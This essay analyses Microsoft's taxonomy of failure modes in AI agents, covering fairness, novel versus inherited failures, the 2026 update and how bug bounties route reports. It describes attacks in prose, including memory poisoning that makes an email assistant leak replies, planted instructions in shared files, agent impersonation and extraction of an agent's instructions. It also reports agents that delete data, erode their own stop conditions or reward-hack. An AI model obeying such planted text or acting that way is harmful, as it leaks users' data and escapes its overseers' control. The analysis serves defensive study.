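Unfair treatment, like loss of trust, can result from an accident or an attack. Microsoft's 2025 edition nevertheless lists bias as a safety failure mode, and Bryan and colleagues use it as their example of a safety failure. Microsoft's announcement qualifies that example by describing a system that serves some users worse than others "without explicit instructions to do so". The qualification matters because an attack may consist of such an instruction.

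### The two entries on bias

The novel entry is harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios, illustrated by the calendar agent that favours staff in the United States. Bryan and colleagues attribute such favouritism to biases in the underlying model, which may determine whose preferences take priority if the designers set no rule.

In the existing entry, bias amplification, the prejudice comes from a user or another agent. The scenario covers only prejudice from a user. A personalised agent repeats the user's misogynistic views to him, which it might not have done without personalisation.

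### Three kinds of unfairness

In version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, which the allocation entry cites, Microsoft (2022) set three fairness goals for its own products.

| Goal | What it covers | What a team must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | How well the system works for different demographic groups | Each group's performance, and the gap between groups |
| Allocation | Who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare | The difference between the rates at which groups get them |
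| Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing output | How the system describes or depicts people, cultures or society | No fixed measure; the team plans its own evaluation |

A speech recogniser that mishears one accent more often than another provides unequal quality of service. This was a practical concern for Microsoft, which reported that it had recorded in the Standard the steps it took to improve its own speech-to-text software (Microsoft, 2022). A lending system that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men allocates loans unequally. An agent that repeats its user's misogyny produces demeaning output.

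The allocation entry blends the first two goals. Its title comes from the second, but its description ends with "differing quality of service", which is the first. The calendar scenario could illustrate either. The agent allocates convenient hours, and Microsoft's guide to impact assessments mentions employee scheduling alongside hospital beds in its example of a system that manages healthcare resources. But one could equally say that the calendar tool works worse for people outside the United States.

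The difference affects how the problem can be fixed. Better training data can improve a speech recogniser for one accent without making it worse for the others. But if two offices are on opposite sides of the world, sparing one a late call means giving the other an early or late one. Somebody has to decide who bears the inconvenience, which isn't a purely technical decision.

The entry is also broader than the Standard in one respect. Both goals protect demographic groups, such as people of a certain age, gender or ancestry. People at one office location aren't obviously such a group, although location often correlates with nationality and ethnicity.

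### Praise planted in a review file

Unfairness also appears among the security failures, though not under that name. In the scenario for targeted knowledge base poisoning, an employee plants self-praise in the coworker feedback that a performance-review agent reads, and gets a better review as a result.

Bryan and colleagues don't discuss how this affects the other employees. If the company divides a fixed bonus pool according to the reviews, honest employees get less. That is an unfair allocation in employment, one of the areas the Standard lists, but it results from an attack on the agent's data.

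The safety column includes a similar dispute, in which employees sue for discrimination over rewards that an agent helped allocate without keeping a record. The company can't tell whether the model favoured some employees, someone tampered with the feedback, or the rewards were fair.

### One disparity with three causes

An invented example shows why the record is so important. A company has offices in Seattle and Bangalore, whose working days don't overlap. Its agent schedules 100 joint meetings, each of them during one office's working day and outside the other's. It puts 80 outside Bangalore's hours and 20 outside Seattle's. The difference in rates, which the Standard uses for allocation, is

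> 80/100 − 20/100 = 0.60

This could happen in at least three ways. The model might default to American office hours. An outsider might add the line "Hold joint meetings in Seattle's working day where possible" to a shared document that the agent reads. Or the manager in charge of scheduling might put the same line in the agent's settings.

| | Model's default | Planted instruction | Manager's rule |
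|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings outside Bangalore's hours | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Meetings outside Seattle's hours | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Disparity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| What the record shows | No instruction about hours | A line from an outsider | A line from the manager |
| Closest entry in the taxonomy | Harms of allocation (safety) | Indirect prompt injection (security) | None that fits well |

The disparity is the same in all three cases because the formula uses only the meeting times. To find the cause, an investigator needs to know what the agent read and who wrote it, and can then remove the suspicious line and run the agent again. If the disparity falls to about zero, the line caused the disparity. If it falls to 0.30, the model's default accounts for half of it.

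Chance also affects the result. If each meeting independently has an 80% chance of falling outside Bangalore's hours, the standard error of the disparity is

> 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.08

so a fall from 0.60 to 0.55 would mean very little.

OWASP's *2. Input threats*, a guide for security staff, lists tests for unwanted bias among the ways to notice that a model isn't working properly. Because such a malfunction may be a sign of an attack, a fairness test could be the first warning of a security failure.

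### Experiments with and without planted bias

Bias can grow in a group of agents even if nobody has interfered with them. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 systems, each from three different language models. The models predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a bank customer was a high credit risk, and debated for up to five rounds to reach agreement. The researchers measured bias partly by the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and women, a measure of quality of service.

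In one of the income systems, the three models had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when they worked alone. Together they had a gap of 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on the format of the debate. In another system, the gap after debate was smaller than any member's. Across all the systems, the gap shrank by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons with a single model, it grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit.

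A change of two points among the 488 people in the income test may be partly chance, so the overall pattern is better evidence than the result for any one system. If the pattern holds, a company could test each model separately, find little bias, and still deploy a biased system. This kind of bias would count as a safety failure under the attacker, property and harm tests.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted the bias themselves. Their agents predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. A covert instruction told some of the agents to favour one sex in borderline cases without revealing it. The researchers then compared the predictions with those of an identical system that had no such instruction, using this measure:

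> shift = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*r*₂ − *b*₂)

*b* is a group's predicted failure rate in the clean system, and *r* is its rate with the planted instruction. Group 1 is the favoured sex and group 2 is the other. Wu and colleagues designed the measure because the usual fairness measures can't distinguish a planted bias from a difference that already existed. It requires a clean system for comparison, so an investigator who doesn't suspect a planted instruction wouldn't know what to remove to get one.

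An instruction to favour female students shifted a single agent's predictions from the records of 395 mathematics students by 0.09 on GPT-5.4 and by 0.39 on Gemini 3. When a second biased agent explained the data to the first, the shift on Gemini 3 rose to 0.50.

The team also tested a safeguard that compared the agent's prediction with one from a conventional statistical model. The system used the prediction if the two agreed and otherwise had a third agent act as judge. When only the predicting agent was biased, the safeguard reduced the shift by 74% on average. When all three agents were biased, Gemini 3's shift was 0.37, about twice the sum of the three separate effects. Wu and colleagues present this amplification as a general tendency of multi-agent systems, but the combined effect exceeded the sum for only two of the five models in the same test.

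The planted instruction worked better when it favoured the sex that already had the higher pass rate. Such an attack could therefore look like a somewhat stronger form of ordinary bias in the data.

Bias amplification falls between these two experiments, since a person supplies the bias but usually doesn't mean to sabotage the agent. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant with long-term memory. The user asked academic questions, and another model added prejudiced remarks to up to 30% of them, such as ones blaming a setback on a group's supposed faults. After every 20 exchanges, the assistant judged people who differed in only one characteristic, for example by estimating their salaries. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores,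 on a scale from 0 to 100.

After 80 exchanges in the tests with the most remarks, this figure had risen by 5.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with one memory system, but by only 1.7 points with another. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash remained fairly stable. When all the remarks concerned one characteristic, such as poverty, bias about other characteristics increased in 70% of the combinations, compared with about half expected by chance.

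In Microsoft's scenario, the agent only repeats the user's views to him. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the user's remarks could also affect other people, for instance if he later asks the agent to assess job applicants. The same remarks would then cause both demeaning output and unequal allocation.

A standing instruction to stay neutral helped only a little. Having a separate model label biased memories before the assistant used them roughly halved the increase, provided that model was capable. The labelling doesn't depend on whether the person who made the remarks was prejudiced or deliberately trying to corrupt the agent, whereas a user asked to check the memories would approve his own remarks.

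### Whether fairness needs its own category

Bias can reasonably be kept under safety because it harms people, usually without an attacker, and because "responsible implementation of AI" clearly includes fairness. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a survey of agent evaluation that also places fairness under safety and alignment. If a company has only a safety team and a security team, the safety team is also the more natural one to handle a biased model.

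The main objection is that a system can be unfair even when nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked it. Under the manager's rule in the scheduling example, staff in Bangalore lose the same evenings, although the agent is following an instruction from someone entitled to give it and its data and service remain intact. The case also doesn't match the example in Microsoft's announcement, because the instruction is explicit.

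Unfairness can also be invisible in any single decision. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5.4 the personas of people who differed in race, gender or political views. Each agent chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation. They collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In 20 of these, the agents could use either a formal channel, such as an online booking system, or an informal one, such as a text message. Agents playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for those playing White, Black and Asian people.

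Neither choice is a mistake, so a reviewer who read the decisions one at a time would find nothing to correct. The 506 situations don't show how common such differences are, because the researchers looked for differences and discarded situations without a clear one.

Microsoft's own Standard supports a separate category for bias. It has one set of goals for fairness, another for reliability and safety, and a third for privacy and security. It recommends failure mode and effects analysis, the method behind the taxonomy, only under reliability and safety. For the first two fairness goals, teams must instead compare groups and consult a lawyer about trade-offs. They must also document the "justifiable factors" behind any remaining differences, a step that would make little sense for a leak of private data.

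Comparing groups also requires statistical care, as Morla and colleagues learned from their own error. They had models judge matched profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the name to suggest one of six combinations of race and gender. An early draft divided the spread of scores across the six groups by the difference between two repeated runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which looked like substantial bias. But six random numbers usually spread further than two, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 even without bias. After they corrected the method, the clearest remaining effects in 7,909 decisions were small ones in hiring, where names that suggested white men scored lowest.

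However, a third column for fairness would create a new overlap, because the planted praise would belong both there and under security. It would be more accurate to classify unfair treatment as an effect, as Microsoft does with loss of trust. A model's own bias and a poisoned file would then be among the failure modes that can cause it. The whitepaper's list of effects doesn't include unfair treatment. The closest effect is user harm, which covers only the agent's user. A rejected applicant or an honest colleague with a smaller bonus may never have used the agent.

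Developers might pay less attention to bias if it were listed only as an effect. It already gets little attention in some of Microsoft's material. When Microsoft (2026) summarised the first edition, it named seven of the 27 entries, all from the security column. It would therefore be safer to add unfair treatment to the effects and keep both bias entries under safety.

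## New failure modes and inherited ones

Microsoft's 2025 edition makes a second division, between novel and existing failures. It classes harms of allocation as novel and bias amplification as existing, although both involve unfair treatment and managers drew up unfair schedules long before there was any AI. Bryan and colleagues use these labels to compare agents with non-agentic generative AI, such as a plain chatbot, and not with computing, automation or organisations in general. A failure can therefore be novel in their sense even if engineers have known about it for forty years.

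Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) use a wider baseline in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They hold that agents introduce failure modes that differ from those of both traditional software and applications built on a language model alone. Fewer of Microsoft's entries would probably count as new by that standard, because traditional software has had problems with impostors and excessive permissions for decades.

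### Two tests in one definition

Microsoft defines a novel failure mode as one that is unique to agents and that nobody has observed in non-agentic generative AI. The first condition concerns what is possible, and the second concerns what people have seen so far.

The calendar agent that favours staff in the United States meets at most the second part of the definition, because this failure doesn't require an agent. Anyone can paste ten people's working hours into a chatbot and ask for a meeting time, and the chatbot might favour the American office for the same reason the agent did. Perhaps nobody had reported a chatbot doing this by April 2025, which would satisfy the second part. A failure in the messages between agents meets both parts.

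This affects how long a failure mode can be labelled new. One report of a biased chatbot schedule would be enough to make harms of allocation an existing failure mode, but no report about chatbots could do the same for failures in messages between agents unless people changed what they meant by "agent".

The definition of existing failure modes also uses a different baseline, "other AI systems", which includes non-generative AI. A failure that is well known in robots but unknown in chatbots could then count as both novel and existing.

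### Older versions of the novel entries

In one agent injection scenario, an attacker targets a system that decides by consensus and adds ten agents that all vote the same way. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur described the same weakness in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share work. These networks often give the same task or file to several machines to limit the damage one bad machine can do, but a machine that poses as many may receive all the copies.

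Douceur, who worked at Microsoft Research, showed that the problem is very hard to solve without a central authority that certifies identities. Machines can then prove they are distinct only by doing something that a single machine couldn't, such as solving many puzzles at once. If the weakest honest machine has computing power *r* and the attacker has *R*, the attacker can pass as

> *g* = *R* / *r*, rounded down

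machines. A network that can tolerate a fraction *φ* of bad identities can then tolerate only *φ*/*g* of bad machines. If *φ* is one third and the attacker is 50 times as powerful as the weakest machine, that is one machine in 150. If the network checks the machines one after another instead of all at once, there is no limit to how many identities the attacker can present.

A company that runs its own agents usually has the central authority that Douceur's networks lacked, because its developers specify which agents the system contains. In Microsoft's other injection scenario, the attacker gains access to the code that defines the system and adds an agent. Controlling who may change the code would help prevent this, while puzzles wouldn't. Douceur's problem is more likely to arise where agents from different organisations work together, which the whitepaper also covers.

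Agents also weaken voting in a way that needs no attacker. Suppose three reviewing agents each make a mistake in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in

> 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of cases. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and the extra reviewers add nothing. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Microsoft's entry covers only malicious agents, so a developer who relied on it might not ask how independent the honest ones are.

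Agent impersonation, in which an added agent takes an existing one's name, is a form of what network engineers call spoofing. A standard remedy is to derive each identity from a cryptographic key that only its owner holds. But this doesn't prevent the ten extra votes, because each new agent can have its own genuine key. Douceur noted that most earlier research had tried to make identities hard to forge and had paid less attention to whether two identities belonged to two different machines. The main difference with agents is that they may find each other by name or by a description in ordinary language, so nobody checks a key unless a developer has added that step.

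Organizational knowledge loss has a precedent in industrial automation. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who only monitor an automated plant lose the skills to run it, yet have to take over when something goes wrong and the work is hardest. She also warned that the first people to monitor such plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors wouldn't have.

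A company that can't keep its own books after its supplier fails is in much the same position. With agents, people can lose relationships as well as skills. Bryan and colleagues expect that when agents attend meetings and deal with one another, the people they represent may lose touch. But they also call this entry a subset of overreliance, for which they cite an OWASP list of risks in language model applications. So even by their account, the general problem isn't unique to agents.

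The prioritization entry has the closest precedent, an entry called "side effects" in Microsoft's own 2019 taxonomy. That entry used an example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase because its goal doesn't mention the vase. The agent that empties a database to make room for new entries does the same kind of thing. This failure counts as novel in 2025 only because agentic AI is being compared with generative AI.

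The robot learned from a numerical reward and may have had no information about the value of vases. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, was trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and can often explain why deleting someone's data is harmful. But as AISI found with Mythos 5, a model may recognise harm when asked and go ahead anyway, so telling such an agent more about the harm may not be enough to prevent it.

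### Why memory poisoning counts as existing

Memory is one of the five capabilities Microsoft uses to describe agents, but Bryan and colleagues class memory poisoning as an existing failure mode rather than a novel one because "a few AI systems" already had memory. They add that the attack is more likely in agents because memory has a key role in most plans for them, and more harmful because agents have greater autonomy.

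This is consistent with the definition, but it sets a low bar. Several other existing entries need more than a plain chatbot. An attacker can't tamper with a tool unless the system has one, or get around human approval unless the system asks for it. Even excessive agency is listed as existing. "Non-agentic" must therefore include chatbots with memory, tools and approval requests, which have several of an agent's capabilities. If chatbots and agents differ in degree, so do many existing and novel failures.

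The label also hides what was new in Microsoft's own email experiment. Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, but someone else usually decides what goes into the collection. The email assistant decided what to store and when to look it up, so a single email could plant a lasting instruction. If the 40% rate in the first test held, the assistant would leak about 40 of the next 100 relevant replies. If the assistant had no memory, the attacker would have to supply the instruction again each time.

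Nine of the whitepaper's 17 explanations of why agents make inherited failures riskier refer to autonomy. The explanation for indirect prompt injection mentions only a greater impact. Microsoft later explained in a security article that an injection can bias what a summarising tool writes, but can make an agent take an action. The attack enters the same way in both cases, but through an agent it may cause a kind of damage that a chatbot never could.

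### Why Microsoft updated the list

Microsoft gave four reasons for the June 2026 update. The first was that open-source software for building agents had become popular before security specialists were ready for it. Its example is OpenClaw, released in January 2026, which had more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. According to Microsoft, an audit soon after the launch found 512 vulnerabilities. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or keys, and 336 add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious.

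The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, had also spread, and 99 vulnerabilities in related software became public in 2025. Companies had begun to use agents that operate a computer through its screen, which the 2025 edition hardly covered.

The remaining reason was that the red team now had a year of experience with deployed agents. Microsoft reports that this experience confirmed some of the 2025 predictions, disproved others and revealed unexpected failures. It doesn't say which predictions were disproved, although that would have been especially useful to anyone still working from the first edition.

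### The seven additions

The table describes the seven new entries. Microsoft itself relates goal hijacking and plugin abuse to the 2025 entries shown in the last column. The other matches in that column are an interpretation.

| New entry | What happens | Closest 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A tool, plugin or prompt template from outside brings in plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Function compromise |
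| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's final goal without fully taking over the agent | Agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to a coordinating agent that doesn't check | Agent impersonation |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | Indirect prompt injection |
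| Session context contamination | Material that an attacker introduces early in a session biases later steps without setting off a safety control at any of them | Memory poisoning |
| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the protocols that connect agents to tools | Function compromise |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it works, such as which tools it has or when it asks for approval | None fits well |

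Supply chain compromise is the only failure mode the announcement describes as novel. The attack delivers natural-language text rather than the malicious code used in traditional supply chain attacks. It leaves the existing code unchanged, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss it. Microsoft argues that this attack wasn't possible until agents began to read tool descriptions written by third parties.

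Visual attacks have a weaker claim to being new, although according to the announcement they have no meaningful precedent in the first edition. The 2025 entry on indirect prompt injection covers "any data source that the agent ingests", which could well include a screen. Microsoft also observes that computer-use agents are exposed to tricks that people previously played on other people. Even if these attacks aren't new, they may still deserve a separate entry for testing and defence, because a filter that reads only text can't inspect an image.

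Capability disclosure counts as an existing failure mode under the 2025 definitions, because chatbots can also reveal their instructions. Microsoft considers such a leak mostly a reputational problem in a simple chat. With an agent, an attacker can use the leak to learn which actions are available and what triggers a request for approval.

The announcement doesn't assign the seven new failure modes to safety or security, or mention moving any older entry. All seven would fit under security. Six of the descriptions involve an adversary or a compromised or malicious component, and the seventh, capability disclosure, involves a loss of confidentiality even when the person asking is just curious.

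None of Microsoft's new entries describes an accident, although there were examples in the year before the update. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, an update to that company's own framework, covers accidents more fully. It includes reward hacking, and it classes the Replit deletion as excessive agency with no attacker or exploit. It also describes an agent eroding its own constraints and stop conditions over a long session. This looks like an accidental counterpart of session context contamination, since both build up gradually. A developer who used only those entries from Microsoft might watch for planted material and overlook an agent that drifts on its own.

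The failure modes Microsoft added probably reflect how it found them, because the update draws on a year of work by a team that attacks systems and so mostly finds new ways to attack them.

### The confused deputy

Microsoft compares inter-agent trust escalation, one of the failure modes it added, to the "confused deputy" problem in traditional software. In the agentic version, ordinary language causes the confusion instead of calls to the operating system.

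The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept statistics. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it could not determine which of its permissions to use for whose request.

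In Microsoft's entry, the compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have, whereas nobody in Hardy's compiler example lied about who they were. His example is arguably closer to indirect prompt injection, in which an agent uses its owner's permissions to carry out a stranger's request.

This affects the remedy. Microsoft recommends that every message between agents carry an identity the receiver can verify, and that a coordinating agent never grant extra permissions because another agent claims a certain role. These measures should work against false claims about identity or role. They wouldn't have protected the billing file, because the operating system had correctly identified the compiler. Hardy proposed attaching permission to each request, so that a user could pass on only the access they already had. A team that took the comparison seriously would need both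 kinds of control.

### What the red team saw most often

The three failures Microsoft's red team reported most often in its year of tests were all inherited. The team found bypassed human approval at "very high frequency", and indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency". The summary of findings also mentions two of the new additions, session context contamination and capability disclosure, but none of the ten entries that the 2025 edition called novel.

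The announcement describes these frequencies only in words. It omits the number of systems tested, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, so a reader can't tell how far apart "high" and "very high" are.

Novel failures may be recorded rarely and still be likely in the systems where they can occur, because most of them need several agents. Suppose a red team tests 100 systems, of which 20 have more than one agent. If prompt injection works in half of all the systems, and impersonation works in three quarters of the 20 where it is possible, the team will record prompt injection 50 times and impersonation 15 times. Prompt injection will look far more common, but a company with a multi-agent system would have more reason to worry about impersonation. The counts also depend on what testers try, and testers will naturally return to methods that have worked before.

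Even so, the finding agrees with a warning Microsoft (2025) gave in January 2025, three months before the taxonomy appeared. Writing about its red teaming, the company said that generative AI amplifies existing security risks and adds new ones, and that many discussions of AI security overlook existing vulnerabilities. A company that began with the novel row of the table would have started with the entries that don't appear in the following year's findings.

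### New tests and old priorities

The "novel" label is most useful for deciding what to test. A team that has only tested chatbots won't have a test for messages between agents, and good results from a single model may not carry over to a group. In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft's researchers found that prompt injection worked well against smaller models such as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 struggled in networks, where single malicious messages spread from agent to agent. The two settings used different models, which have since been superseded, so the network may not explain the whole difference. Prompt injection is an existing failure mode, so failure modes without the "novel" label can also need new tests.

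The label can also show where a team lacks expertise, provided the team then looks for it beyond generative AI. Impersonation may be new to someone who tests chatbots, but a network engineer will recognise it. Someone who has studied pilots or plant operators will have ideas for maintaining skills, such as having staff occasionally do the work by hand. A team can therefore use a narrow baseline to find gaps in its tests and a wide one to find people who have dealt with the problem before.

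Novelty is a poor guide to what a team should fix first. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates the severity of agent failures by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how autonomous the agent was and whether people could detect the failure before it did harm. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they call illustrative, but the criteria are sensible, and a failure doesn't score higher on any of them for being new. In Microsoft's table, offensive language in an agent's log is a novel failure and an approval bypass that lets an attacker send out a company's files is an existing one, but most companies would rightly fix the bypass first.

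Inherited failures can also become more urgent without changing. Microsoft cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that the number of active agents in businesses will grow from 28.6 million in 2025 to more than 2.2 billion by 2030. If the projection is right, a weakness that affects a constant share of agents will affect about 77 times as many in 2030 as in 2025.

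## Who is responsible for each kind of failure

Bryan and colleagues wrote the 2025 edition for people who build and defend agents, but they didn't assign any of its 27 failure modes to a team. Most of the advice on design is addressed to "developers". The taxonomy mentions defenders under indirect prompt injection, and "agent owners" once, as people who may face legal trouble if an agent keeps no record of its decisions. A company that adopts the taxonomy has to decide for itself which team handles each failure. The labels "safety" and "security" may seem to show how to divide the work, especially if the company already has a team for each.

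### Four duties

Being responsible for a failure can mean at least four things:

- preventing it, by designing and testing the system so that it rarely happens;
- receiving reports of it from users, staff and outside researchers, and deciding where they go;
- fixing it, which includes cleaning up the damage;
- answering for it to customers, regulators and courts.

In a small firm, one person may handle every kind of failure, but with agents, responsibility is often split between companies. Suppose a shop uses a customer service agent that a software supplier built on another company's model, and a stranger tricks the agent into revealing a customer's address. The supplier could have limited which addresses the agent can look up. The customer will complain to the shop, which has to answer to her. Only the model's developer can train it to resist such tricks better.

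Calling this a security failure helps find people with the skills to prevent and fix it. It helps much less in deciding who should take the customer's call, since she doesn't know how the stranger got her address.

### How Microsoft's labels became procedures

Microsoft used its 2019 taxonomy to assign work. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that the company changed its Security Development Lifecycle, the process its engineers follow to build secure software, to account for the taxonomy. Incident responders also received a "bug bar", a scale for rating the severity of reported flaws.

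Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote the bug bar's supplement for AI. The research behind it covered both intentional and accidental failures, but the supplement covers only the intentional ones. Responders could look up the threat if a system misread an image because an attacker had added noise, but not if fog caused the same misreading. Other teams may have dealt with such accidents, and responders need to concentrate on attacks. Still, the distinction between intentional and accidental failures was first used to describe them, and in the supplement it determined which ones appeared on the responders' scale.

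In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a newer severity scale to give outside researchers and its own engineers common terms for discussing the impact of AI flaws. The scale has three categories: manipulating a model's individual responses, manipulating a model during training, and using a model to infer confidential information.

Microsoft rates many of these flaws by what an attacker can achieve. As of November 2024, it rated a prompt injection "critical" if it let an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. It rated the injection "important" if the user had to click something first. If the attacker could only influence what the model wrote, Microsoft gave no severity rating and classified the problem as a content-related issue, which it assesses separately under its responsible AI principles.

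Reports of the same hidden sentence on a web page could go to different reviewers depending on the product. In a tool that only summarises pages, the sentence would be a content issue. Once developers let the tool send email, the sentence might allow an attacker to steal data, and the report would become a security matter. The developers who add the email function might not realise that they have also changed who should receive reports about the summaries.

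The scale also conflicts with Microsoft's later experience. It puts prompt extraction, getting a model to reveal its standing instructions, out of scope however confidential the instructions are. But in the 2026 update, Microsoft reports that many of its red team's highest-impact attacks depended on first extracting details of how the agent worked, often just by asking. Unless Microsoft has since changed the scale, a researcher could report one of the new failure modes and be told it isn't a vulnerability.

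### What Google and OpenAI accept

Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain why a company might separate reports of security vulnerabilities from reports of abuse risks. A security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix. An abuse risk often comes from a useful feature, which the company may want to keep while making it harder to exploit on a large scale. Both kinds of report can involve an attacker, so the distinction depends on the repair rather than on malice.

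In October 2025, Google moved AI issues from its abuse programme to a new one that pays up to $20,000. Bonuses can raise a single payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what Google accepts, including attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data, copy a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. Google excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues because it classes them as content-related, and asks people to report them through the product, with details of the model and context.

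Press accounts differ on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. Both accounts could be right if Google judges an injection by its result. The bounty would then cover an injection that leaks a user's files, as a data leak, but not one that only makes the model write nonsense.

OpenAI runs separate bounties for safety and security failures. It launched the safety bounty in March 2026 for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The safety bounty covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks an agent, if they work at least half the time, and other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the harm is plausible and material (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for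 particular dangers, such as biological risks. Reports of ways to reach data or features beyond a user's permissions go to the security bounty.

The table compares how the three companies' published rules would treat four kinds of report. Some of the entries are inferences from general wording.

| Report | Microsoft's severity scale | Google's AI programme | OpenAI's bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes an agent leak its user's data | Critical or important | Accepted as a data leak | Safety, if it works at least half the time |
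| A jailbreak makes a model use rude language | Responsible AI assessment | Report through the product | Excluded |
| A software flaw lets a user see someone else's data | Existing security scale | Accepted as a data leak | Security |
| An agent does serious damage with no attacker | No category | Probably report through the product | Safety, if the harm is plausible and material |

Only OpenAI's rules clearly offer a reward for reporting an accident. But OpenAI's safety programme also covers hijacked agents, which Bryan and colleagues list under security.

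Whether a failure is classed as safety or security could affect what researchers earn. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety bounty pays up to $7,500. Under the security bounty, critical flaws in core products can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. These are maximums, and a hijacking that exposed many customers' data might qualify for the higher security rewards, but researchers still have a financial reason to present a borderline finding as a security flaw. OpenAI limits the effect of this incentive by having both teams triage submissions and move them between programmes according to "scope and ownership".

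The 50% threshold helps triage staff to confirm a report, but it measures reliability rather than danger. The first version of Microsoft's attack on the email assistant worked in four of ten cases and would have missed the threshold. If each relevant reply has an independent 40% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in five replies is

> 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

A researcher needs many more than ten trials to show that a borderline attack qualifies, because an attack with a true success rate of 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding four times or fewer in ten attempts.

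The label also affects what the public learns. Security specialists track flaws by CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers only to flaws that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and sends jailbreaks and hallucinations to other channels. Even a security flaw generally gets no number if it exists only on OpenAI's servers. The catalogue will therefore include few of the failures in OpenAI's hosted agents, whether they are labelled safety or security.

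Many AI companies offer researchers less than this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies usually covered unauthorised data access and the copying of models, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. Someone who found an agent inventing melting points might only be able to report it to customer support.

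### An improvement that helped the attacker

Microsoft's memory-poisoning experiment shows why clear reporting channels aren't enough. The email assistant often replied without checking its memory, which a product team would consider a defect because replies that ignore stored information about a project are worse. Instructing the assistant to search its memory first fixed this defect but made the attack succeed about twice as often.

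The rate at which the assistant leaks messages is the product of two others:

> leak rate = share of replies that use the memory × share of those that follow the planted instruction

In the first test, the assistant looked 40% of the time and obeyed every time it looked, so it obeyed in 40% of cases overall. After the change, it looked every time and obeyed in more than 80% of cases. The product team has good reason to make the assistant look more often, while the security team tries to make it obey less often when it does.

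Suppose the security team adds a filter that reduces obedience from 100% to 40%. On the original assistant, this cuts the leak rate from 40% to 16%. If the product team then makes the assistant check its memory before every reply, the leak rate returns to 40%, and customers are no safer even though both teams have met their targets.

The sample was small. If "more than 80%" meant nine of ten, a gap at least as large as the one between the two tests would occur about 6% of the time even if the new instruction made no difference. Bryan and colleagues also directly observed a change in how often the assistant checked its memory, which is better evidence because it explains the rise.

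Their remedies also need both teams. They suggest requiring outside approval for anything the assistant stores, checking stored text before it influences a reply, limiting which parts of the system can write to the memory, monitoring it live and letting users edit it. Security engineers can set the limits and run the monitoring, but the product team has to design a screen for editing memories and decide how many approval requests users will tolerate. A sensible rule would require anyone who changes how the assistant uses its memory to rerun the security team's attack before release.

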